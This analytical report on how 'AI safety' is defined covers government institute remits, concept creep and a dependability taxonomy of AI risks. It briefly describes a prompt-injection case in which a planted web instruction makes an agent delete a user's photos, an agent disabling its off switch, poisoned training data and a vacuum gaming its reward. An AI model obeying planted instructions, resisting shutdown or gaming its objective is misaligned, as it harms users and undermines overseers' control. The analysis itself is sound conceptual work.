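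The summit also led to a series of scientific reviews under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) divided risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and later editions kept this division. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), drew on 96 experts and listed specific risks in each category.

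- Malicious use covers fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical attacks.
- Malfunctions cover reliability issues, bias and loss of control.
- Systemic risks cover jobs, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright.

The report thus classifies reliability as one kind of safety risk, as Leslie did in 2019, which is the reverse of what Avižienis and colleagues intended. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticizes the report from a system safety standpoint, partly for this reason. Copyright is even further from the engineers' concerns. Training a model on a novelist's books without paying may be unjust to the novelist, but it would not obviously count as a safety failure under any of the engineering definitions, except perhaps Leveson's broadest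 one.

### Two governments drop the word

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and, according to the release, "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change".

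Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that other parts of the department dealt with bias. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee the same day, Kyle (2025) gave another reason, that the change matched what the public expected of such a body.

The record does not support the word "always", because the 2023 plan named biased output and discrimination among the properties to test. In February 2024 the institute's chair, Hogarth (2024), announced in *AI Safety Institute* that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead its work on societal impacts. Hogarth's later remark that security was the focus "from the start" suggests that it may well have had most of the staff and money, but bias was plainly in the original remit. The Independent's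 *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes objections from technology experts, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute.

The new name did not bring the institute closer to the engineers' vocabulary either. Suppose a paying customer asks a chatbot for a poison recipe and receives it. The system's confidentiality, integrity and availability may all be intact, so dependability engineers would see no breach of security. The danger is to public security rather than computer security. Kyle also told Parliament that the institute would study risks from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, so its remit still included loss of control, even though "security" usually suggests a human attacker.

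On 3 June 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess foreign AI systems and guard against what the department considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. In early 2024, according to Albergotti, the institute's mandate had ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. The announcement mentions neither privacy nor workforce skills, and it uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Carvao (2025) interpreted the change as a shift from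 long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition.

The international review kept its title but narrowed its scope. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) covered only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities. They said they had consulted widely and wanted to complement other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and added a section on human autonomy. The governments hosting the summits had also stopped putting "Safety" in the title after Bletchley, calling the next three the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit (in Paris) and the India AI Impact Summit.

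| Concern | UK government, 2023 | Bengio, 2025 | Kyle, 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Bias | Included | Included | Left to other teams | Dropped |
| Privacy | Included | Included | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Jobs | Not on the test list | Included | Not mentioned | Included |
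| Reliability | Not on the test list | Included | Not mentioned | Included |

Only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control appear in all four columns. Even the 2026 review, the narrower of the two editions, includes effects on jobs, which fall outside the IEC's definition of safety.

### How officials and companies use the word in late 2026

Other people do not always use the word as these official remits do. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots might harm children and teenagers. OODA Loop's *Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Snap face FTC probe* reports that the FTC asked what the companies had done to "evaluate the safety of these chatbots when acting as companions". Here "safety" covers a teenager's emotional attachment to a program.

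A year later the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Walker (2026) connected the inquiry with undisclosed "AI security incidents" in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. In October the FTC sent both companies formal demands for documents. The news site Axios published the story, *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), with one title about "safety incidents" and another about "consumer harms". Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays Curi's report that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Most of these labels are the journalists' own, and the FTC does not need a definition of AI safety to enforce consumer law. Still, the coverage suggests that "safety", "security" and "consumer protection" have become nearly interchangeable in ordinary use.

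OpenAI uses "safety" in both a wide and a narrow sense. On 29 October 2026 it published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* in the "Safety" section of its website. The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave, reorganized around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. The website's label therefore covers all five, but the document itself uses the word more narrowly. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting "firm safety boundaries" and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. Doing work that people can rely on comes under care.

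OpenAI distinguishes working reliably from avoiding harm, roughly as dependability engineers do, but without using their terms. The new headings probably do not reflect a change in what the company counts as safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

### Fearnley and Habli on concept creep

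Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, explain the growth of the term as "concept creep", which the psychologist Nick Haslam described in 2016 as the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone weaker. The word later came to include single or unintentional acts, which Haslam calls vertical creep because the concept extends down to milder cases. It also came to include adults in workplaces and abuse online, which he calls horizontal creep because the concept extends out to new kinds of case.

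Fearnley and Habli measure creep against the definition of safety used in safety science, their name for the engineering tradition. A system is safe in this sense if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment in the setting where people use it. Harm to health includes severe psychological injury, such as trauma, as well as broken bones and burns. They chose this definition because many writers describe AI safety as an extension of safety engineering, standards such as IEC 61508 already use the definition, and it is clear enough to measure changes against.

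Fearnley and Habli find horizontal creep in two places. The first is systemic injustice, meaning discrimination and other harms that social structures maintain. Their evidence includes the Bletchley discussion paper, the UK institute's list and an article in *Science* by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who wrote that making AI safe includes reducing risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. Fearnley and Habli claim only that safety engineers treated injustice as a side issue, not that the engineers were indifferent to it.

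The second is existential risk, the danger that advanced AI causes human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilization. This part of the argument is weaker, because extinction would kill everyone and death is the most basic harm in the engineering definition. Fearnley and Habli fairly answer that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value, which are new kinds of harm. But the field that took the name "AI safety" was concerned with catastrophe before it added everyday accidents. Yampolskiy and Fox were writing about "AI safety" and superintelligence in 2012, before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* applied the term to cleaning robots. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly describing a shift from safety in general to AI safety in particular, and for existential risk this shift explains most of the change they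 describe.

They use "vertical creep" to mean the move from severe psychological injury to emotional wellbeing in general, including moods, attitudes and loneliness. They cite a proposal by Zhang and colleagues to add a mental health benchmark to safety assessments of language models. They attribute the lower threshold partly to concern for vulnerable users, who can be seriously harmed by effects that most people would shrug off. But some of their examples are not mild. They include depression, yet a severe depression is surely as grave as the trauma that their starting definition already covers. Offensive remarks and compulsive scrolling are the clearest cases, because nobody would once have reported them to a safety engineer.

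Fearnley and Habli identify two benefits of the widening, though they do not say whether it has been good or bad overall. A broad concept encourages people to look at all of a system's harms together and notice how they interact. It could also improve safety cases, because developers would have to state which harms they mean and for whom they have reduced them. This second benefit is still mostly a hope, since Fearnley and Habli report that arguments about physical harm still dominate the literature. Developers can also name the harms they mean without calling them all safety.

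The main drawback of these broader definitions is conflict within the field. Some researchers object to including social justice, and others do not want to be associated with the movements that promote work on existential risk. Fearnley and Habli also warn that merging safety with other good properties can hide trade-offs between them and make it unclear what a benchmark should measure. At worst, it permits safetywashing, which means presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety. They conclude that the concept could become "operationally meaningless" if everything counts as a safety issue, but that a strictly traditional concept could miss real harms.

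### Technology or politics

Fearnley and Habli argue that the concept of safety expanded as "a direct consequence of technological advancement". Older systems, such as the controls of a nuclear plant, followed fixed rules within clear boundaries, so they could do only certain kinds of harm. AI systems adapt to their users, converse on any subject and reach huge numbers of people. Emotional wellbeing is the best example for their argument, because people did not become dependent on conversation with older systems such as railway signals. The timing also fits their argument. The minister Michelle Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the foreword to the UK institute's founding plan.

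The arrival of chatbots explains less well why "safety" came to include bias. Varshney was already discussing unfair loan decisions and prison sentences in 2016, years before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT, governments gave "safety" bodies money, staff and early access to new models, so it began to matter which concerns those bodies covered. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledged this when it asked for an expansive definition and named the official bodies that should adopt it.

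The British and American governments also defined safety differently in the same week, while looking at the same models, so the difference cannot have come from the technology. Nelson pointed out that Britain narrowed AI safety at Bletchley to technical questions about future systems, while the American vice president gave a speech that included teenagers' mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers.

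The contraction of 2025 is even harder to explain by technology alone. AI systems became more capable and more widely used that year. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people used the leading systems every week. If new capabilities and wider use broaden the meaning of safety, official remits should have grown. Kyle did give one technological reason in the letter to the committee chair, a clear rise over 18 months in the capabilities most relevant to national security. That explains why the institute would do more on weapons and cyberattacks, but not why it would stop working on bias, which Kyle never claimed had gone away. Fortune (2025) placed the British decision among calls to be less risk-averse about AI, and Lutnick's complaint about censorship was openly political.

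Claims about hidden motives deserve more caution. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that people who work on bias were probably broadening the term "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". He presented this as a guess and gave no evidence for it in the article. Krueger instead remembers that people worried about extinction broadened the term themselves to gain respectability.

Fearnley and Habli concede much of this near the end of their paper, where they call the scope of AI safety "inherently political" and describe its expansion as a tool in struggles over resources and influence. This concession is more convincing than their main claim. New technology created some harms and made others more common, but companies, campaigners and ministers decided which of them to call safety problems. The British government's decision to rename its institute also suggests that "safety" still brought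 bias to mind, since Kyle could otherwise have dropped bias from the institute's work and kept the name.

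## Where today's AI safety topics fit in the dependability taxonomy

Governments and companies could move bias and privacy in and out of "AI safety" because the term has no fixed categories. The dependability taxonomy has fixed categories, which already covered most of the topics now called AI safety. The main exceptions are cases where a system harms people while doing what its owner asked.

### Ten topics in the taxonomy's terms

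The classifications in the table below are this report's own. Avižienis and colleagues wrote in 2004, before most of these topics had names, and might classify some of them differently. Each row is based on one example, because a topic such as jailbreaks covers many different incidents. The agent in the last row is a model that takes actions, such as browsing the web or running commands, as well as writing text.

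| Topic and example | Fault | Did the service meet its specification? | Attribute lost | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs: a car's vision model, trained in sunshine, meets snow | Gap in the training data, or a specification that left out snow | No, if the specification covers snow | Reliability; safety if the car crashes | Passengers and other road users |
| Adversarial examples: stickers make the model read a stop sign as a speed limit | The attacker's stickers and a weakness in the model | No | Reliability; safety if the car crashes | Passengers and other road users |
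| Poisoned training data: planted images teach the model to misread any sign with a yellow square | Malicious fault during development | No | Integrity; then reliability and perhaps safety | Passengers and other road users |
| Fabricated answers: a chatbot invents a drug dose | Weakness left by training | No, if its function includes giving correct facts | Reliability; safety if someone takes the dose | The user or a patient |
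| Misspecified reward: a robot vacuum cleaner dumps its dirt to collect it again | Specification fault | Yes, but it did not do what its designers intended | Reliability | The owner |
| Jailbreaks: a user talks a chatbot out of its restrictions | The user's prompt and a weakness in the model | No | Security | Often third parties, sometimes nobody |
| Weapons help: a model with no restrictions helps a poisoner | None, unless the specification should have forbidden it | Yes | None clearly | The poisoner's victims |
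| Biased lending: a bank's model wrongly refuses one group more often | None by the bank's own specification | Yes | None | Applicants |
| Leaked personal data: a chatbot repeats a phone number from its training data | Memorized data that a question can draw out | No | Confidentiality | The owner of the number |
| Loss of control: an agent disables its off switch | A goal that its developers did not intend | No, if the specification requires it to accept shutdown | Maintainability and integrity; safety if the result is catastrophic | Possibly everyone |

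### Topics that fit directly

Unfamiliar inputs, adversarial examples, poisoned data, fabricated answers, jailbreaks and leaked data all fit without much strain, though some of them need explaining.

In the first row, the fault is the vision model's inability to cope with snow, which was dormant all summer, and not the snow itself. There may also be a fault in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues count an incomplete description of where people will use the system as a fault, so if nobody mentioned snow, the specification is faulty even though the model may be as good as its developers planned.

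Stickers and snow both trigger a weakness that was already in the model. Avižienis and colleagues made a similar comparison for older systems, likening an intrusion to a physical disturbance that gets in because a device lacks shielding. Robustness, in their sense, covers how well the model copes with both stickers and snow.

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts attacks on machine learning by whether they damage availability, integrity or privacy, and puts adversarial examples under integrity. For NIST, an attack violates integrity if it makes a system perform badly in the way the attacker wants. In the 2004 taxonomy, though, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the system, so the stickers don't violate it, because they alter only the road sign. Poisoned training data violates integrity in both senses, because the attacker has changed the model itself. It belongs with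 Trojan horses and logic bombs, which are harmful code hidden inside a program.

An invented drug dose is a "content failure", meaning the information is wrong rather than early or late. It is also an unsignalled failure because nothing warns the user, which is much of the danger. This row is difficult because we have to decide what the chatbot's function was: the same invented dose would be correct service if the user had asked for a scene in a hospital drama.

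Under the taxonomy, jailbreaks count as security failures because security requires "availability for authorized actions only". A system that does something for a user who has no permission for it has therefore failed, even if nobody stole or changed any data. A developer's list of forbidden uses can serve as what Avižienis and colleagues call a security policy, which they treat as a partial specification. NIST instead adds a fourth kind of attack for generative AI, "misuse enablement", in which the attacker gets around restrictions that the system's owner has set. Both schemes depend on there being restrictions to break, so a model without any cannot be jailbroken.

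Leaking personal data is a loss of confidentiality, but privacy is broader than confidentiality. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, counts developers' collection of people's data without their consent as a privacy issue. A company that trains a model on private messages without asking may wrong the people who wrote them even if it keeps the messages confidential.

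### Goals that the specification got wrong

If we treat the vacuum cleaner's reward as its specification, the robot complies with it, but its service still fails because the specification is faulty. It contains what Avižienis and colleagues call an unwarranted assumption, that collecting more dirt always means a cleaner floor.

The designers may even have known that the reward was crude. The taxonomy has a class for deliberate but non-malicious faults, which usually come from trade-offs over performance, ease of use or cost. Choosing a reward because it is easy to measure can be such a trade-off. Developers often recognize this kind of decision as a fault only after the system behaves unacceptably.

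The classification would change if the written requirement had been "keep the floor clean" and a programmer had turned it into the dirt-collecting reward. The specification would then be sound and the fault would lie in the programmer's implementation, although the robot would behave identically in both cases.

Alignment raises the same problem on a larger scale. Nobody can write a complete specification of what people value, so a misaligned system may meet every written requirement and still depart from what its developers or users wanted. The taxonomy can describe this only as a specification fault, which is little help to a developer who wants to find the fault before it does harm. If the objective was right but the model learned something else from poor data, the misalignment is instead an ordinary development fault, like the vision model's trouble with snow.

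Loss of control involves both maintainability and integrity in the taxonomy. Avižienis and colleagues give administrators the authority to manage, modify and repair a system, and they define a "service shutdown" as an intentional halt by an authorized entity. An agent that disables its off switch damages maintainability because it takes that authority away. It also damages integrity, because their definition of integrity rules out actions that prevent correct upgrades of information.

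The taxonomy has no good description for a system that itself exceeds its authority, perhaps without anyone having meant harm. Its intruders are malicious people or programs in the system's environment that try to exceed their own authority. Avižienis and colleagues did mention HAL, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an example of the "emergent properties" that might surprise engineers once systems become too complex to understand, but they did not give such properties a class of their own.

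### Harm from a system that works as specified

Unfair decisions and misuse are harder to place, because they can happen without anything going wrong in the system. For example, suppose 1,000 people who would repay a loan apply to a bank, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The bank's specification allows its model to refuse at most 6% of such people. The model refuses 16 from group A (2%) and 40 from group B (20%). That is 56 wrong refusals, or 5.6%, so the model meets its specification even though creditworthy applicants from group B are ten times as likely to be refused as those from group A.

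The bank could add a clause limiting the ratio between the two groups' refusal rates, much as Varshney proposed in 2016. The same model, making the same decisions, would then be failing. But the taxonomy does not require the clause, because it defines a system's function by what somebody intends the system to do. Here the bank decided that, and the applicants had no say.

The taxonomy has no attribute that describes the harm to applicants who are unfairly refused a loan. Safety comes closest, but Avižienis and colleagues suggest grading safety failures by whether they endanger human lives, which a refused loan seldom does. One solution is to treat fairness as a separate property. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) uses lending as an example of unfair treatment and makes fairness one of six dimensions of trustworthiness. Reliability,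 data protection, and safety and security are separate dimensions.

Help with weapons is harder to classify, because the harm may be catastrophic. The 2004 definition of safety, by itself, covers a model that helps someone make a nerve agent. The rest of the taxonomy does not support that reading very well, because it traces harm to errors and faults, and a model that answers a chemistry question accurately has not made an error.

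If a company says it forbids helping poisoners, one can fairly argue that its developers never intended such help, so the specification left out a prohibition and the case belongs with the vacuum cleaner. This argument is too broad as a general rule. If every harm proves that the specification was incomplete, then no system that meets an adequate specification can ever do harm, and checking whether a system met its specification doesn't help us identify who needs protecting.

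System safety avoids this difficulty because it starts from losses and works back to hazards, whether or not anything has failed. In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car is required to get into the right lane before a turn. A car that cuts across traffic to do so meets this requirement but endangers other people. Analysing the risk of a collision leads to a second requirement, that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A dependability engineer could also add that rule to the specification, but system safety has a procedure for discovering that the rule is needed.

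Khlaaf handles bias in the same way. The hazard is a language model whose biased output disproportionately harms or benefits different groups. To illustrate the method, Khlaaf informally rates the hazard's severity as "critical", because it could injure several people or cause serious errors for many, and its likelihood as "occasional", between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Neither rating is based on measurement. The severity scale comes from earlier work that adapted MIL-STD-882, the US military's system safety standard, to language models by adding new kinds of harm and loss. System safety can therefore treat an unfair decision as a hazard, but only after someone adds unfairness to the list of losses.

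### Three borders between safety and security

In the table, a jailbreak is a security failure, though many AI companies would call it a safety problem. Engineers had trouble separating safety from security long before chatbots. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared definitions of the two words in the power grid, nuclear power and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. There are at least three ways to separate the two for AI.

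The simplest way to distinguish safety from security is by intent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, call a system safe if it avoids causing unintended harm, and secure if it withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that noise on the line may garble, so she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob repeats the computation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows the message has changed. This does not stop an attacker, Eve, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To guard against that, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key shared only with Bob.

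Random noise and a deliberate attacker can do the same damage, but defending against them takes different tools, which is a good reason to sort problems by intent. Lin and colleagues put bias, fabricated answers and natural changes in inputs under safety, and jailbreaks, poisoned data and adversarial examples under security. This splits robustness between the two fields, with snow under safety and adversarial stickers under security. Requests for help with weapons are harder to place. Someone who uses a model to help make a poison intends harm, but is attacking the victims rather than the model, so the case does not match the definition of security. Lin and colleagues still put intentional misuse under security.

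Safety and security can also be distinguished by the direction of harm. Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from harming its environment, and security as preventing the environment, often an adversary in it, from harming the system. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) had already made this distinction. Hankin (2017), in *The interaction between safety and security*, presented it alongside the distinction by intent, which he thought missed some essential aspects of both concepts.

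"Red teaming" can be classed as safety or security work, depending on whether the two are distinguished by the direction of harm or by intent. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organization can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a language model to see whether it produces harmful answers. Khlaaf counts this as safety work because the harm would come from the model. Lin and colleagues list red teaming under security, though they also want red teams to look for safety failures. Taken literally, the distinction by direction would also have the odd result of making a lightning strike on a railway signal a security matter until a train crashes.

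The third border, from the 2004 taxonomy, is based on what the system has lost and who had permission. Avižienis and colleagues define security as "the absence of unauthorized access to, or handling of, system state". Safety depends on how bad the consequences are, so one incident can be a failure of both safety and security.

To compare the borders, suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarize a web page and tidy a folder, but someone has planted a sentence in the page telling any AI agent to delete the user's files. The agent obeys, and the user loses ten years of family photos. NIST explains that this kind of attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on through the same channel, so an attacker can slip instructions into the material. NIST compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into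 a field such as a website's search box.

The loss of the photos is a security failure if we classify it by intent, because somebody attacked the agent. If we classify it by direction, the answer depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system is the agent, the photos are part of its environment and their loss is a safety failure, although the attack on the agent was a security matter. If the system is the whole computer, the harm came from outside and the loss is a security failure. The loss is a security failure under the 2004 definitions, because someone without permission destroyed the files, but it is probably not a safety failure, because losing photos is not catastrophic.

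Small changes to the story change some of these answers.

| Incident | By intent | By direction of harm | By the 2004 definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction; photos lost | Security | Safety or security, depending on the system's boundary | Security |
| An honest but outdated note that the agent misreads; photos lost | Safety | Safety or security, depending on the system's boundary | Security only if the deletion went beyond what the user authorized |
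| A planted instruction; hospital records lost and a patient dies | Security, leading to a safety failure | Safety, because the patient is outside the computer system | Both |

The 2004 definitions seem the most useful for classifying an incident afterwards, because they rely on what an investigator can usually find out, such as what changed, who had permission and how serious the result was. Intent can be harder to establish, since the person who wrote a strange sentence on a web page may never explain its purpose. Intent is more useful earlier, when developers are choosing defences and need to know whether they face random noise or an adversary.

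Companies have to decide which team handles such incidents. OpenAI has separate safety and security programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws in its products. The safety programme accepts reports of attacks like this one, in which text from a third party can reliably hijack a user's agent. Lin and colleagues would send those reports to the security team. According to SecurityWeek, the safety programme is for issues that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, and the two teams may pass reports to each other "depending on scope and ownership". NIST uses both terms, writing that a hijacked agent may cause "security or safety violations".

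### Whether an insecure system can be safe

Safety and security have separate definitions, but engineers cannot work on them separately if attackers can make a system dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues make this point in their subtitle, "If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe". Their argument is about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. They went claim by claim through an outline safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient, to find out what changes when someone might attack the device.

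An attacker doesn't change the hazards, because an overdose is equally dangerous whoever causes it, but may greatly change the likelihood of an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one ordinary web page in a million contains wording that makes the agent delete every file. Without an attacker, an agent that reads 1,000 pages has about a 0.1% chance of deleting them. An attacker who discovers the wording can put it on a page the agent is sure to read, raising the chance to nearly 100%, and tests on ordinary pages would not reveal this higher risk.

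Other parts of the argument also weaken. The safety case for the pump claims that the device a hospital receives is equivalent to the one evaluated, but an attacker might tamper with it on the way. It also claims that the pump will stay safe, but attackers improve, so the hospital may have to replace the pump sooner. The evidence becomes less certain too, since a malicious testing tool could be designed not to report what it finds. Confidentiality also matters, because leaked design details can help someone plan an attack. In another paper with the same main title, Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues repeat that a safety-critical system must be secure to be safe.

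Hankin reports the objection that engineers can use insecure components safely if they limit what those components can affect. For example, a developer could let the agent move files to a recycle bin but never empty it. A planted instruction could still hijack the agent, but the user would get the photos back. This objection seems right, and it narrows the argument without refuting it. The safety case no longer depends on the agent being secure, but it does depend on the security of whatever stops the agent from emptying the bin. Engineers can therefore show that a system with an insecure part is safe if they can also show that an attacker cannot get past the limits on that part.

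Bloomfield and colleagues keep safety and security distinct by splitting the claim that a system is "safe and secure" into issues that concern only safety, only security, or both. For example, a worn bearing in the pump could be purely a safety issue because it involves no attacker, and the theft of a valuable algorithm could be purely a security issue because it harms no patient.

### Three senses at a 2025 workshop

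Engineers and machine learning researchers who meet to discuss safety also use more than one definition of it. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a workshop that Rajeev Alur organized at the University of Pennsylvania on 26 February 2025. The workshop brought together researchers from a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems and others who work on machine learning theory and language models. Most of the programme's researchers came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, so they were closer to the engineering tradition than most people in AI safety. One group discussed the definition of safety and sorted the participants' answers into three senses.

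- Safety with respect to system states. A car never exceeds the speed limit, or a small drone never hits the ceiling. Looser versions included avoiding harm and avoiding catastrophic failures.
- Safety with respect to adversaries. A system keeps working properly when someone tampers with its inputs.
- Safety with respect to people. A system can explain what it will do, why, and where its limits are, so that the people around it do not see it as unsafe.

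The first sense resembles Rueß and Burton's description of safe emergency braking as a set of states that the car must not leave. It matches the 2004 safety attribute only if leaving those states would be catastrophic, and a car can, for example, break the speed limit without hurting anyone. The sense concerned with adversaries covers robustness against malicious faults, so it brings part of security under safety.

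The sense of safety concerned with people has no counterpart among the attributes of dependability. It is closer to dependability as a whole, which Avižienis and colleagues define in terms of justified trust. The workshop's report says people should consider a model unsafe if it makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons. In the 2004 taxonomy, that model has delivered correct service. An engineer might suspect a dormant fault and trust the model less, but the model has not yet failed, let alone catastrophically.

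Participants agreed that safety depends on context. In programming languages it can mean type safety, which rules out certain errors in how a program handles data. In generative AI it can mean that a model does not make things up, and in autonomous aircraft it can mean that the aircraft avoids collisions. The report also compares a robot that spills water in a laboratory with one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. The mistake is the same, but the wet floor is much more likely to hurt someone in the home.

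## The case for keeping the engineering meaning

Some engineers think AI researchers should adopt the meaning of "safety" already used in safety-critical industries. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025), a short paper for the European Dependable Computing Conference, proposes defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Like the definition in IEC 61508, this one depends on a judgement of which risks are acceptable, an idea Habli traces to Lowrance. Most of the paper explains the definition's individual terms.

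- Use. Safety depends on the setting, which includes other software, equipment, people and politics. A hospital may rely too heavily on AI because it is short of staff.
- Cause. AI can cause harm directly, by steering a car, or indirectly, by advising a doctor who makes the final decision.
- Harm. This means mainly damage to people's physical health, then to property and, more recently, to psychological health and the environment.
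- Risk. Some of the uncertainties are hard to quantify, such as how people will actually use the system.
- Unacceptable. Somebody has to decide to whom a risk is acceptable, and given what else. Habli wants the people affected, or their representatives, to take part.

When a system has one purpose, engineers can estimate how often a given failure would happen and what would follow, such as a car misreading a "slow down" sign in fog. Developers of general-purpose models often avoid naming a purpose or setting, so nobody has a firm basis for such an estimate. Under Habli's definition, the claim that a chatbot is safe is incomplete because it leaves out what people are using the chatbot for.

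### Alignment as a requirement

Khlaaf argues that AI researchers confuse safety with a system doing what people want from it. To engineers, a "system requirement" is a statement of what a system must do to satisfy its stakeholders' needs. Khlaaf classes "value alignment" as a kind of system requirement because what people value is part of what they need. Safety engineers then look for harm the system might do while meeting its requirements.

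Khlaaf says that equating safety with meeting a system's intent has allowed developers to "abdicate safety". Khlaaf's example is a self-driving car that cuts across traffic to reach the right lane. The car is doing what its passenger wants, but a developer who showed only that would not have shown that the car is safe for the lorry drivers who have to brake hard.

This is a good argument against equating safety with obedience to users. It is less effective against researchers who want AI to respect what people in general value, since a car that endangers lorry drivers does not respect those values. Khlaaf replies that even a system with well-intentioned specifications will do unexpected harm, so developers still need a risk assessment. That seems right, but it shows only that developers cannot assume they have succeeded at alignment, and leaves open whether success would make a system safe.

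Khlaaf also says that alignment should not count as a subset of safety, which goes too far. Avižienis and colleagues count an inadequate specification as a source of failure, so finding what a specification omits is dependability work, and much alignment research does this. Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm, and an agent's resistance to being switched off is such a condition. Alignment research that removes this hazard is safety work, even though alignment does not establish safety.

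### Reliability without safety, and safety without reliability

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, by Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, takes up Leveson's warning against equating safety with reliability. Dobbe objects to the statement in the 2025 International AI Safety Report that no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe actions by general-purpose models. In Dobbe's view, the statement treats safety as the reliability of a model's outputs.

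Dobbe uses weather forecasting in aviation to show that a safe system can have unreliable parts. An AI model may get the forecast wrong, which can be expensive, but crews receive real-time measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. To take invented numbers, suppose the model misses a dangerous storm on 1 flight in 100, and crews fail to notice 1 in 100,000 of the storms it misses. Crews would then meet a dangerous storm unprepared on 1 flight in 10 million.

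A more reliable model could make flights more dangerous. If it misses a storm on only 1 flight in 1,000, crews may come to trust it and check less carefully. If they now fail to notice 1 in 1,000 of the missed storms, the crew will be unprepared for a storm on one flight in a million. That is ten times the danger, even though the forecasts are ten times better. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes such complacency as a general problem with using people as a backup for automation.

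Dobbe uses facial recognition to show that reliability is not enough for safety, since it can work perfectly for someone who wants to persecute a minority. This is a poor example for defending the traditional meaning, because Habli would call deliberate, malicious harm a security matter. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is a better one, because the legs and the software both met their requirements and nobody intended harm.

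The distinction between reliability and safety matters more when something can catch a model's mistake before it injures someone. A pilot with radar, for example, can correct a bad forecast. But if a patient asks a chatbot for a dose and takes it without checking, nothing catches a wrong answer, so making the chatbot more reliable makes the patient safer. Dobbe's argument is a reason to find out which situation a model is in before counting work on its reliability as safety work.

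### The model and the system around it

Testing the forecasting model alone cannot establish that a flight is safe if its safety also depends on pilots and instruments. Dobbe concludes that models cannot be safe in isolation and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Kroll and colleagues add that scores for fairness, alignment or robustness describe a component, even if it is a very large model. The "AUC" in their title is a common measure of model performance, and the rest echoes *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about cars.

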